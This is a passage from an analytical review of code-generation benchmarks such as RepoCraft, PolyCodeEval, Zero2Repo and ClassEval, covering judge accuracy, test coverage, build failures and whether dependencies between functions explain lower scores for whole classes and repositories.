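Adapting a test to a program's units is harder than adapting it to the program's names. Suppose add_funds() adds its input to the total unchanged and current_balance() divides by 100, as in the mixed-units Ledger. The rewritten test adds 5, gets back 0.05 and fails. But the judge might decide that add_funds() expects cents and change the input to 500, which makes the test pass. If the agent documented the input as cents, the program is correct and the change is fair, but if the agent documented it as dollars, the change hides the bug.

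### Coverage and scores

RepoCraft also measures how much of the original's range a generated project covers. From each project's official documentation, Luo and colleagues compiled a list of categories. For requests there are 22, including cookie handling and proxy support. A clustering program assigns each feature of the generated project to the nearest category or to none, and a language model corrects the result. Then

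Coverage = categories with at least one feature / all categories

One feature is enough to cover a category, so a project with a single broken proxy function still covers proxy support. Features are also sometimes assigned to the wrong category. In a published example, density peak clustering, a way of grouping data, counts towards the category for measuring how good a grouping is.

The table shows the main results, in percent.

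| System | Coverage | Voting rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroRepo (o3-mini) | 81.5 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| ZeroRepo (Qwen3-Coder) | 75.1 | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 54.2 | 52.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 42.0 | 37.9 | 14.5 |
| Codex CLI (o3 pro) | 28.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| Original projects | – | 92.0 | 81.0 |

ZeroRepo, Luo and colleagues' own system, plans the features, files and data flows as a graph before it writes any code. Its coverage comes from that plan and includes features that may not work, so the pass rate is the better basis for comparison.

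### How often the judge gets it wrong

In the last row of the table, the original projects passed only 81.0% of their rewritten tests, even though they contain every algorithm. The procedure therefore rejects correct code in roughly one case in five.

How often this happens depends heavily on the judge. *Repo0* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 as judges instead of o3-mini. The original's pass rate rose from 72.3% to 94.1% on requests, from 87.2% to 94.2% on statsmodels and from 81.6% to 96.3% on django. A system's score in one paper therefore can't be compared with a score in the other.

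Luo and colleagues had people check each step. When the algorithm was present, the search found the right code 84% of the time for ZeroRepo and 89% for Claude Code. Of 100 rewritten tests checked per system, 90 were correct for ZeroRepo and 91 for Claude Code. Most of the faulty tests had a wrong import, name or input, which would normally make correct code fail, but one would have passed whatever the code did.

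The vote has the opposite bias. It often accepted algorithms that were missing, though it almost never rejected one that was there. People checked 200 tasks per system, and the published rates imply that the vote accepted 28 of the 100 algorithms missing from Claude Code's repositories and 40 of the 54 missing from ZeroRepo's. ZeroRepo's projects are larger, so they probably contain more functions that look right at a glance. The same rates imply a "yes" for 92% of ZeroRepo's sampled tasks, far above its overall 75%, so the sample may not be typical. A wrong "yes" distorts the pass rate less, because the code still has to pass a test.

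The judge, o3-mini, may also have been biased towards projects built with the same model. On 100 sampled tasks, the projects ZeroRepo built with o3-mini had a pass rate of 69% when o3-mini judged them and 62% when people did. For Claude Code, the rates were 36% and 33%. With so few tasks, the larger gap for ZeroRepo could be chance, and ZeroRepo still led by 29 points when people judged.

### Good programs rejected, faulty ones accepted

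Each procedure makes its own kind of mistake:

| Procedure | Correct code it can reject | Faulty code it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| RepoZero's output comparison | Code that formats a right answer differently or avoids a bug in the original | Code that fails only in calls the test program doesn't make |
| RealBench's tests | Code that works under other names or in other classes | Code with faults in untested lines or sequences |
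| RealBench's grades | Code with a sound structure that differs from the diagram | Code that reads well but computes the wrong result |
| RepoCraft's rewritten tests | Code that the judge can't find or calls wrongly | Code whose fault the rewriting hides |

RepoZero shares a weakness with the recorded tests in RealClassEval, because both count whatever the original does as correct. A second weakness is that its 40 inputs per task usually vary the amounts but not the order of the calls, which the test program fixes. If that program makes a deposit, then a withdrawal, and prints the balance, the Ledger with the incomplete withdraw() passes on all 40 inputs, because nothing calls undo() afterwards.

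*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, checks for both kinds of mistake before releasing a task. It specifies only the names and inputs that outside users need and leaves the rest of the design to the agent. An adapted copy of the original must pass the hidden tests, and versions with deliberately inserted faults must fail them. The tests also work out expected results without running the agent's code, for example by computing a digital signature separately.

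Zero2Repo has 17 tasks in six programming languages, and a task counts as completed only if every test passes. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of them in OpenAI's Codex tool, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 in OpenCode. Across 18 combinations of model and tool, 121 attempts failed after a full run of the tests, and 95 of those had passed at least 90% of the tests.

The inserted faults show that the tests can catch bad code, but not that a correct program with a different design would pass. The adapted copy can't show that either, because it comes from the original. The agents' successes are better evidence. For each of 16 tasks, at least one agent passed all the tests working from the specification alone, so those tests don't require knowledge of the original's internals. No agent completed the remaining task, a navigation filter written in C. The best attempt passed 316 of 320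 tests, and the published results don't show whether the last four are hard or unfair.

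## PolyCodeEval: the same projects as functions, files and repositories

Models complete far fewer whole repositories than single functions, but most of the evidence comes from benchmarks built on different projects. These benchmarks differ in language, subject, description and tests as well as task size, and those other differences can matter more. Claude Opus 5, for example, had a much higher completion rate on E2E-SWE than on NL2Repo-Bench, even though E2E-SWE's projects are larger.

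In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by taking every task from the same 58 open-source projects. (This is not the Yang who worked on Zero2Repo.) The team released the benchmark in October 2026 with results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. An earlier benchmark, ProjectEval, described the same project to models in a few sentences, a checklist or a skeleton, but the model always had to write the whole project. PolyCodeEval also varies how much code the model writes.

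### Four tasks from one project

Yang and colleagues started with more than 120 candidates and kept the projects that built, passed their own tests and needed no private services. The final set has 13 projects in Python, 12 in Go, and 11 each in Java, JavaScript and C++. Each project supplies tasks at four levels:

| Task | What the model gets | Number of tasks | Average size of the original (lines) |
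|---|---|---|---|
| Repository from requirements | A written specification and an empty folder | 58 | 2,464 |
| Repository from a skeleton | The specification, plus the folders, files, public interfaces and build settings | 58 | 2,464 |
| One file | A description of the file and its functions, and the file with the function bodies removed | 150 | 898 |
| One function | The function's name, inputs and description | 2,324 | 29 |

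For the invented bank library, the agent might write only deposit() in a function task and all of ledger.py in a file task. A skeleton task would supply all the files without working code, much like Commit0's emptied libraries. If the agent were given only the requirements, it would also have to decide which files to create and how to build the project.

The levels overlap in size. Of the 58 repositories, 20 have fewer than 500 lines, while 16 of the 150 files have at least 2,000.

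The tests for whole repositories check behaviour through commands and public functions, so they do not depend on the internal structure. For a file or a function, a program puts the generated code back into the original project, builds the project and runs the tests that use that code. The all-dollars Ledger could therefore pass as part of a whole repository, but its deposit() would fail as a function task.

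The original code passes the tests for all 2,590 tasks, which rules out impossible tests but not gaps in the descriptions.

### What the projects' own tests missed

Before using the projects' own tests, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the code those tests executed. Average line coverage was 79.7%, and only 27 of the 58 projects exceeded 85%. Java projects averaged 31.3%, but at least 20 of the 31 projects that did not exceed 85% were in other languages.

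Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for the functions, branches and unusual inputs that the existing tests had missed. With these tests, every project exceeded 85%, and the average rose to 93.9%.

The original coverage figures show the risk of reusing a project's tests without checking them. If the tests execute 31% of a project's lines, a model can get many of the other lines wrong and still pass. A comparison between languages would then favour Java for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. REPOCOD's test selection avoids the worst of these problems.

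Yang and colleagues kept an extra test only if the original project passed it, so a bug or an arbitrary choice in the original can become a requirement, as it can with Pynguin's recorded tests. This matters most for Java, where on average only the new tests execute more than half of a project's lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models evaluated, and the study doesn't measure whether it had an advantage on tests it had written.

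### Scores by task and language

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the code built and passed every test. "Direct" means the model answered a single prompt and could not look at the rest of the project or run anything. Codex ran GPT-5.4, and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task and system | C++ | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository from requirements, Claude Code | 18.2 | 16.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 7.7 | 22.4 |
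| Repository from requirements, Codex | 18.2 | 33.3 | 36.4 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| Repository from a skeleton, Claude Code | 0.0 | 58.3 | 18.2 | 45.5 | 30.8 | 31.0 |
| Repository from a skeleton, Codex | 9.1 | 50.0 | 18.2 | 45.5 | 23.1 | 29.3 |
| File, GPT-5.4 direct | 46.8 | 65.7 | 48.3 | 73.1 | 38.5 | 55.3 |
| File, Sonnet 4.6 direct | 53.2 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 65.4 | 30.8 | 57.3 |
| File, Codex | 66.0 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 88.5 | 61.5 | 76.7 |
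| File, Claude Code | 46.8 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 15.4 | 56.7 |
| Function, GPT-5.4 direct | 52.4 | 46.6 | 33.3 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 48.8 |
| Function, Sonnet 4.6 direct | 29.1 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 56.3 | 26.2 | 40.4 |
| Function, DeepSeek-V4 Pro direct | 52.2 | 52.4 | 35.0 | 64.3 | 28.2 | 50.7 |
| Function, RepoCoder with GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 77.3 | 42.1 | 71.7 |

The best overall rates were 71.7% for functions, 76.7% for files and 31.0% for repositories. At the repository level, small differences within a language mean little, because one project out of 11 changes the rate by about nine percentage points.

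RepoCoder, a method from 2023, searches the project for code similar to the unfinished function, drafts the function, and uses the draft to search again. It used about ten times as many tokens as answering directly. With GPT-5.4, it nearly doubled the Java score but made no difference in Python. *MRG-Bench* (2025) also reports that the effect of project context differs considerably between languages.

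The two newer retrieval methods in the study, HCP and AlignCoder, scored 68.9% and 50.3% with GPT-5.4. Some of their other results look like technical faults. With AlignCoder, only 16.7% of DeepSeek's JavaScript functions built, compared with 98.3% when the model answered directly. With HCP, 4.7% of Sonnet's Java functions built, compared with 43.2%. Drops this large are more likely to come from answers in the wrong format than from unhelpful extra context.

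On files, Codex improved on GPT-5.4's direct answers by 21.4 points, while Claude Code did no better than Sonnet alone. Claude Code produced nothing to evaluate in 20 of the 150 tasks because it stopped abnormally or exceeded a ten-minute limit. Excluding those tasks would raise its success rate from 56.7% to about 65%, but they may have been harder than the rest.

### Why files scored higher than functions

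The best file score is higher than the best function score partly because the systems were different. Codex could read the project, edit the file and use tools, while RepoCoder only added code to a prompt. Yang and colleagues ran no agents on the function tasks.

But files also scored higher than functions when the same model answered directly, by 6.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.9 for Sonnet. The mix of languages doesn't explain this, because giving the function tasks the same mix as the file tasks would slightly lower GPT-5.4's score on functions, to about 47%.

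A better explanation is that the file prompt contains more information. It describes every function the model must write and includes the emptied file, which can show the names and types to use. In a function task, a model answering directly starts with just that function's name, inputs and description. Only 63.5% of the single functions GPT-5.4 wrote this way built, even though the surrounding code worked. With RepoCoder, 85.4% did.

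Formatting may also play a part. In Python, all of GPT-5.4's files built, but only 71.4% of its single functions did. Missing information probably didn't cause so many build failures, because Python doesn't check names and types before running a program. Perhaps some functions ended up with the wrong indentation when they were put back into their files, which is enough to make a Python file unusable.

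Files also pass more often than their number of functions would suggest. The 150 files contain at least 1,891 of the function tasks, or about 13 each. As in ClassEval, the failures cluster. One compilation error fails a whole file, but when files that GPT-5.4 wrote directly did build, 78% of them passed every test.

### Repositories that didn't build

Whole repositories also failed to build in many cases. The published percentages convert to these counts, out of 58 projects:

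| System and input | Didn't build | Built but failed a test | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, requirements | 15 | 30 | 13 |
| Codex, requirements | 21 | 25 | 12 |
| ChatDev with Sonnet 4.6, requirements | 25 | 23 | 10 |
| ChatDev with GPT-5.4, requirements | 31 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude Code, skeleton | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Codex, skeleton | 23 | 18 | 17 |

ChatDev simulates a software company in which agents with different roles design, write and test the program.

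Yang and colleagues conclude that agents need to prioritise build settings, outside packages and consistent interfaces. That would help, but when Claude Code and Codex were given only the requirements, most of the projects they got wrong still built. If all of Claude Code's projects had built, and the additional ones had passed at the same rate as the others, it would have completed about 30% of its projects instead of 22%. The projects that built passed an average of 91.0% of their tests for Claude Code and 88.5% for Codex, so many of them may have had only small faults.

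The same mistake can appear as a build failure in Java and a test failure in Python. A Java compiler rejects a call to a method that doesn't exist, whereas Python raises an error only when the program reaches that call. Twelve of Claude Code's 13 Python projects built, but only one passed every test. Of its 11 Java projects, nine built and four passed.

In *Toward Executable Repository-Level Code Generation via Environment Alignment*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes by inspecting by hand every failed Python library that models had written directly for NL2Repo-Bench. Missing outside packages or broken references between the library's own files contributed to 34.7% of GPT-5's failures, 68.9% of DeepSeek-V3's and 30.9% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Broken internal references were more common than missing packages.

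One of their examples has both faults. The program uses the requests package without listing it as a dependency. Its main file also imports app.client, but that module is in a folder called src. Python raises the same kind of error for both faults, and someone who installs requests will then run into the wrong import.

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, found a similar balance in 300 projects generated by Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. They tried to run each project on a clean machine with only the packages the agent had listed, and 68.3% of the projects ran. Missing packages caused only about a tenth of the failures. Most of the others came from faults in the code itself, such as wrong file paths and bad syntax.

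In that study, 89.2% of the Python projects ran, compared with 61.9% in JavaScript and 44.0% in Java. The Java figure reflects differences between the agents as much as the language, since 80% of Claude Code's Java projects ran but only 24% of Codex's. In PolyCodeEval, by contrast, both agents' JavaScript projects built less often than their Java projects when the agents had only the requirements.

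Some projects build but never start. *RepoGenesis* (2026), a benchmark for generating web services, reports missing or faulty start-up scripts and calls written for an outdated version of a framework. Code with outdated calls can be syntactically valid but crash when it runs.

### What the skeleton changed

Both agents completed five more projects with a skeleton, which should make a repository easier to write because it settles the file layout and the names that the tests use. However, fewer of their projects built with one, so Yang and colleagues describe the overall effect as inconsistent. They report no significance test for the five-project gain.

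The average share of tests passed changes in the opposite direction from the number of complete projects. The published averages leave out projects that didn't build. If those count as zero, Claude Code's average falls from 67% to 57% with a skeleton, and Codex's from 56% to 54%. The skeleton also more than doubled each agent's cost.

The effect differed by language. In Go, JavaScript and Python together, Claude Code went from seven complete projects to 16, and Codex from six to 14. In Java and C++, Claude Code fell from six to two and Codex from six to three. Most of the decline was in Java, where the number of projects that built fell from nine to three for Claude Code and from eight to three for Codex.

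Yang and colleagues say the agents had trouble fitting their code into a fixed structure. They may be right, but faulty skeletons could produce the same pattern. With skeletons, the two agents built the same number of projects in four of the five languages, although they used different models. In Java, each built three projects. Two passed every test and, judging by the averages, the third passed none. These matches suggest that both agents failed on the same skeletons, though the counts can't prove it. Yang and colleagues had run the tests on the original repositories, but that doesn't show that the skeletons work. They could have checked this by putting the original function bodies back into each skeleton and building the result.

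### Writing a function alone or with its neighbours

The most direct comparison in PolyCodeEval holds the function and its tests constant and changes only how the model came to write it:

1. The model writes a whole file from the file prompt.
2. A program cuts out one of the functions and puts it into the original project, where all the other functions are the original ones.
3. The tests for that function run, and the result is compared with the result for the same function when the model wrote it alone.

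GPT-5.4 got 50.1% of 1,891 functions right when it wrote each one separately and 55.0% when it wrote them as part of a file. Sonnet 4.6 improved more, from 40.2% to 51.6%. Both differences were statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to seeing the code of related functions, but the file prompt omits the original function bodies, so the only related code the model sees is what it has just written. The prompt does include descriptions of the other functions and the layout of the file, which the model lacks when it writes a function alone. The experiment shows that the combination helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of the extra information from that of writing related functions together. One could isolate the effect of related code by adding only the original neighbouring functions to the function prompt.

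Formatting could also account for some of the gain. A function cut from a complete file is likely to have the right form for that file, while a function written alone may not. Sonnet's single functions failed to build more often than GPT-5.4's, and Sonnet also gained more.

The procedure can also hide some of the benefit, because it fails functions, like those of the all-dollars Ledger, that work with each other but not with the original code. This may help explain why the extracted functions passed no more often than whole files (55.0% versus 55.3% for GPT-5.4), even though a file passes only if all its functions work. Another possible reason is that long files fail more often and contribute more functions to the average.

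The significance tests probably overstate the certainty too. They treat the 1,891 functions as independent, but they come from no more than 150 files, and a single misunderstanding can affect every function in a file. Sonnet's 11.4-point gain is large enough that this may not matter, but GPT-5.4's 4.9-point gain is less certain.

### What still differs between the levels

Using the same projects removes many differences between the tasks, but no system in the study worked at all four levels. The models answered directly only for functions and files, and the agents worked only on files and repositories. When models answered directly, scores did not fall from functions to files. Codex's score fell from 76.7% on files to 29.3% on repositories with a skeleton and 20.7% on repositories without one. Joining the two comparisons into a single curve would confuse the effect of task size with the effect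 of the tools.

The descriptions also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them all from the original code, and it also had the tests for whole repositories. A function of 29 lines gets its own description, while a repository of 2,464 lines gets a specification that summarises its main requirements. The summary is likely to leave out more details, which the agent then has to guess. The three models under evaluation scored the descriptions for completeness and clarity, and three of the researchers checked and revised those that scored low. As with NL2Repo-Bench's documents, reviewers who can see the original code may overlook what is missing.

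The tests also change, from the project's own tests for files to tests of outward behaviour for repositories. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) suggests how much this can matter. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked on 30 tasks from NL2Repo-Bench, whose tests check modules separately, and 30 from ProgramBench, whose tests run the whole program. After five minutes, the teams passed 47.2% of the NL2Repo-Bench tests and none of the ProgramBench tests. After 20 minutes, the two scores were almost equal. The tasks came from different projects, but the early gap fits the design of the tests, since even a program with good parts can't produce any output until they are connected.

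Only the function and file tasks come with working code around them, so the amount of new code and the number of places where it can conflict increase together as the tasks get larger.

### Newer models

Newer models are considerably better than the three that Yang and colleagues tested. On Vals AI's leaderboard for *ProgramBench*, dated 19 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each fully rebuilt at most one of 200 programs, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro rebuilt none. Claude Fable 5.2 rebuilt 38 and Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt 37. Fable 5.2 passed at least 95% of the tests on 127 programs. The newest models would therefore probably complete many more of PolyCodeEval's repositories.

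Build failures may also have become less important. In the Zero2Repo results, 121 attempts failed after a full run of the tests, and only three of those had passed fewer than half of the tests. A project that couldn't build or load would normally have passed none. Another 51 attempts never got a complete test result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or didn't submit its work, and some of those may have contained broken projects. Zero2Repo also installs the necessary tools and packages in advance, which removes one common cause of build failures.

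## How much of the drop in scores comes from dependency

Models often get most of a class's methods right and still fail the class. On ClassEval-Pro, Qwen3-480B wrote 84.2% of the methods correctly but only 45.6% of the classes. Strict scoring would produce a gap even if the methods were independent, so the gap isn't evidence that models fail to keep methods consistent with each other. Chen and colleagues take it as such evidence, and Liang and colleagues interpret a similar gap on ClassEval-TDD in the same way. More direct evidence suggests that dependency makes code harder to write, but no study seems to have measured how much of the drop it explains.

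### What strict scoring does by itself

If a class has m methods and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole class right with probability p^m. A model that gets 90% of its methods right would complete 66% of classes with four methods and 39% of classes with nine.

The table applies the formula to published scores, using the average number of methods per class: 4.12 for ClassEval and 9.3 for ClassEval-Pro.

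| Model and benchmark | Methods correct (%) | Classes expected if independent (%) | Classes correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ClassEval | 62.8 | 15 | 37.6 |
| GPT-3.5, ClassEval | 50.4 | 6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-480B, ClassEval-Pro | 84.2 | 20 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ClassEval-Pro | 80.5 | 13 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5.1, ClassEval-Pro | 61.3 | 1 | 27.9 |

Every model completed more than twice as many classes as the formula predicts. The gap between method and class scores is therefore smaller than independent mistakes would produce, so it can't be evidence of poor coordination.

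These predictions are rough. ClassEval-Pro's method count seems to include constructors, and leaving them out raises the prediction for Qwen3-480B to 24%. Using the average number of methods per class also makes the predictions too low, because short classes raise the expected score more than long ones lower it. If half the classes had two methods and half had six, GPT-4's expected score would be 23%, compared with 16% if all had four, but still well below its actual score of 37.6%.

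### Why failures cluster

The formula predicts too few complete classes because failures are concentrated in some classes. GPT-4 got about 153 of ClassEval's 412 methods wrong, all in the 62 or so classes that failed, which is about two and a half wrong methods per failed class.

One reason is that some classes are easier than others. Suppose GPT-4 gets each method right 93% of the time in half the classes and 33% of the time in the other half. With four methods per class, it would get 63% of the methods and 38% of the classes right. These are almost exactly its real scores, even though the example contains no coordination failures.

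Another reason is that a single fault, such as a missing class definition, can make every method fail at once. This probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored so far above its predicted 1%, since many of its methods failed every test. Faulty benchmark tasks can also concentrate failures, although repairing ClassEval raised most models' scores by only about five points.

But dependency also makes failures cluster. If deposit() and withdraw() both call a faulty to_cents(), one mistake makes all three methods in the class fail. For a given number of failed methods, this raises the class-level score, because the failures are concentrated in fewer classes. A class-level score above p^m therefore doesn't show that a model coordinates its methods well.

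Dependency can also lower p. ClassEval's method-level tests check fields, so the mixed-units Ledger fails the test of deposit(), and a conflict between two methods counts as one wrong method. Comparing the method score with the class score can't reveal this effect, because it has already lowered the method score.

A clearer sign of poor coordination would be a class whose methods all pass their own tests but fail when a test calls them in sequence. Neither Du and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how many classes fail this way. In ClassEval-TDD, apparently at most six of DeepSeek-V3's 32 failed classes failed this way, and the annotators of ClassEval-Pro attributed only 13 of 500 failures to integration. Both figures depend on whether the tests call methods in the sequences that would expose these failures.

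### Classes with and without calls between methods

Liang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by splitting the 100 ClassEval-TDD classes into 55 in which at least one method calls another and 45 in which none does. The table shows the results for both groups with the test-driven method, in which the models saw some of the tests and could correct their code.

| Model | Classes with calls (%) | Classes without calls (%) | Methods that call another (%) | Other methods (%) |
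|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.3 | 75.6 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 41.8 | 51.1 | 66.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 58.2 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 58.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 63.6 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.5 | 75.6 | 86.9 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 92.7 |

Every model scored 8 to 16 points lower on the classes with calls. Liang and colleagues conclude that dependencies within a class are a main cause of class failures.

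The groups are too small to support such a firm conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash has the largest gap, with 35 of 55 classes correct in one group and 36 of 45 in the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.636 × 0.364 / 55 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 45) ≈ 0.088

The gap is 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 34. For gpt-oss-120B, the gap is 8 points, with an interval from −9 to 26.

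All eight models show the same pattern, but they all worked on the same 100 classes. If the 55 classes with calls happen to include more of the difficult tasks, every model will do worse on them, whatever the reason for the difficulty. Testing more models on these classes can't rule this out.

Averaged over the models, 60% of the classes with calls were correct, compared with 71% of the others. The classes with calls may have scored lower because they have more methods, since dividing work into helpers adds methods. Liang and colleagues don't report how many methods the classes in each group have. If methods failed independently, having one and a half times as many would be enough to produce the gap, for example 4.8 per class instead of 3.2. Because failures cluster, the difference in the number of methods would have to be larger.

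Comparing individual methods avoids this problem. On average, 83% of the methods that call another method were correct, compared with 89% of the rest. Du and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2023. But methods that call others may be longer or more complicated, and in both benchmarks a correct method can fail because a method it calls is wrong.

The comparison also doesn't treat shared fields as dependencies, so the mixed-units Ledger would count as a class without any. About 65% of ClassEval's methods use a field, so many of the 45 classes probably have shared state, and the gap doesn't measure how much difficulty that state causes.

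### Reusing a function the model has just written

HumanEval Pro tests calls between functions on a smaller scale. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro*, paired each HumanEval problem with a harder one whose solution should use the first, and the model has to write both. (This is a different Yu from the one behind CoderEval.) In an invented example, the first function adds 1 to every number in a list, and the second applies it to each row of a table and returns the row with the largest total.

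OpenAI's o1-mini solved 96.2% of the original problems and 76.2% of the new ones. (A table in the same paper gives 97.6% for the originals.) GPT-4o fell from 90.2% to 75.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 92.1% to 72.6%. Strict scoring can't explain falls this large, because if o1-mini had a 96.2% chance of getting each of two independent functions right, it would get both right 92.5% of the time.

So the second function must be harder than the first, but the added difficulty may not come from reuse. Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 write the new problems and required the problems to include further programming challenges. DeepSeek-V2.5 solved only 73.8% of the new problems. A fairer comparison would use the same new problems but either supply a correct first function or remove the need for one.

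The way the task was presented also caused some of the drop. When the prompt included one worked example, o1-mini's score rose from 76.2% to 84.8%, recovering more than two-fifths of the loss. Many of the failures were NameErrors (undefined names), which a model could cause by writing only the second function and calling the first as if it already existed. This is a real failure to connect two pieces of code, but a clearer prompt might prevent it.

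The results for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B suggest that inflated HumanEval scores may explain part of the drop. Before instruction tuning, the model scored 65.9% on HumanEval and 61.6% on HumanEval Pro. Afterward, it scored 92.7% and 70.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does little for code that reuses other code. But if reuse were the main difficulty, the base model's score should have dropped by more than four points. The tuning data may have included many problems like those in HumanEval, which would have raised the HumanEval score more than the model's general ability.

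Newer models also have trouble building on earlier functions. *CodeFlowBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) split solutions to programming problems into their functions and had models write them one at a time, helpers first, with the earlier functions in the prompt. For comparison, the models also wrote all the functions at once. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Contest problems, one at a time | Contest problems, all at once | GitHub code, one at a time | GitHub code, all at once |
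|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.5 | 37.6 | 34.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6 | 47.9 | 33.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 | 56.7 |

The functions depend on each other in the same way in both conditions, although Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to the difficulty of managing dependencies. The conditions differ in whether the model writes the functions together. Doing so helped here, as it did in PolyCodeEval when models wrote a whole file instead of single functions.

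They also compared programs with different structures by dividing the number of functions by the depth of the dependencies. A simple chain, in which each function calls the next, has a ratio of 1. GPT-5 solved 30% of the contest problems with that ratio and none in the group with the highest ratios. But problems with more functions also tend to have higher official difficulty ratings, which approach 2,900 for problems with more than seven functions. Those ratings reflect how hard the whole problem is to solve, including difficulties other than connecting its functions.

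Problems without dependencies weren't always easier. GPT-5 apparently solved 18.5% of the contest problems that need only one function, compared with 26.5% overall. Wang and colleagues note that some difficult contest problems, such as those in number theory, can be solved with a single function.

### Studies that account for length

Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025), in *Breakpoint*, come closer to separating the effect of dependency from that of length. They deleted the bodies of functions in real Python projects and had agents rewrite them. They told each agent which function was missing and let it change only that one. The agent succeeded if all the project's tests passed.

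For each function, they measured the number of lines and its "harmonic centrality", which is higher when more of the project relies on the function. Each function that calls it directly adds 1, each function two calls away adds 1/2, each function three calls away adds 1/3, and so on. If deposit() and withdraw() call to_cents(), and an import function calls deposit(), then to_cents() has a centrality of 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5.

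A regression on length and centrality estimated the effect of each with the other held fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of success by about 55%, and the same increase in centrality cut them by about 20%. For a task with a 50% chance of success, these changes would lower the chance to 31% and 44%, respectively. Adding centrality to a model that already included length raised McFadden's R², a measure of fit where higher is better, only from 0.216 to 0.221.

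This is the best available evidence that length matters more than position in a network of calls. However, the centrality measure counts the code that depends on a function, while a model writing that function mainly has to deal with the code the function depends on. For example, to_cents() could have hundreds of callers but contain only one line of arithmetic. A function with many callers may also have more tests, and Hariharan and colleagues require all of them to pass, so the 20% effect may come partly from stricter testing.

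In a second experiment, they inserted faults into several functions at most four calls apart, without telling the agent where. OpenAI's o4-mini solved none of the tasks with four faults. It could have failed to understand how the functions were connected, but the number of faults alone could also explain the result, as with the number of methods in a class. An agent that repairs a single fault 40% of the time would repair all of four unrelated faults only 2.6% of the time. Tasks with four faults in unconnected parts of the project would have shown whether the connections mattered.

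*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) is the study that holds the amount of work most nearly constant, though it doesn't involve writing code. It gives models a set of invented functions to call and asks for one final value. A function called with the wrong inputs returns a random number and no error message, so a mistake can pass unnoticed into later steps.

Every task in this part of the study required ten calls, but the dependencies between them varied. At a depth of 1, the model can call nine functions straight away and pass their results to the tenth. At a depth of 9, each function after the first needs the result of the one before. GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time at a depth of 1 and less than 30% of the time at depths of 4 to 8. With about 50 runs at each depth, chance can't explain a difference that large. GPT-5 did slightly better on chains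 and near-chains than on branching structures of medium depth, so chain length wasn't the only difficulty.

Dependency alone can evidently make a fixed number of steps much harder. It is less clear how far this applies to programming, because the models had to keep track of values that a program would store in variables. When every function also returned a list of all the values found so far, GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required calls rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. A model writing a program still has to remember what each variable means, which Maekawa and colleagues didn't test.

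### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these studies has models write matched programs of the same length, with and without shared state. Such an experiment could start from two versions of the same task:

```python
# separate functions
def deposit(total, dollars):
    return total + 100 * dollars

def balance(total):
    return total / 100

# shared state
class Ledger:
    def __init__(self):
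        self.total = 0

    def deposit(self, dollars):
        self.total += 100 * dollars

    def balance(self):
        return self.total / 100
```

The skeleton would supply the constructor, so the model would write two bodies of one line each in both versions. Each task would have three conditions:

1. **Separate functions.** The description says that total is in cents. The tests follow a sequence of deposits and balances but supply the correct total before every call, so one function's mistake can't affect the next.
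2. **Shared state, unit given.** The model writes the class from the same description, and the tests run the same sequence on one object.
3. **Shared state, unit open.** The description doesn't give a unit, and the tests check only the balances. The model can store dollars or cents as long as both methods agree.

In all three conditions, a task would count as solved only if every function worked, so strict scoring would affect them equally. A drop in scores from the first condition to the second would show the effect of sharing state when the specification has settled the details. A further drop in the third would show the effect of having to choose a convention and keep to it. ClassEval largely removes that difficulty by providing the constructors. The tasks would need to be harder than this one, since current models would rarely get it wrong. Adding undo() would make it harder, because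 withdraw() would then have to store information that only undo() uses.

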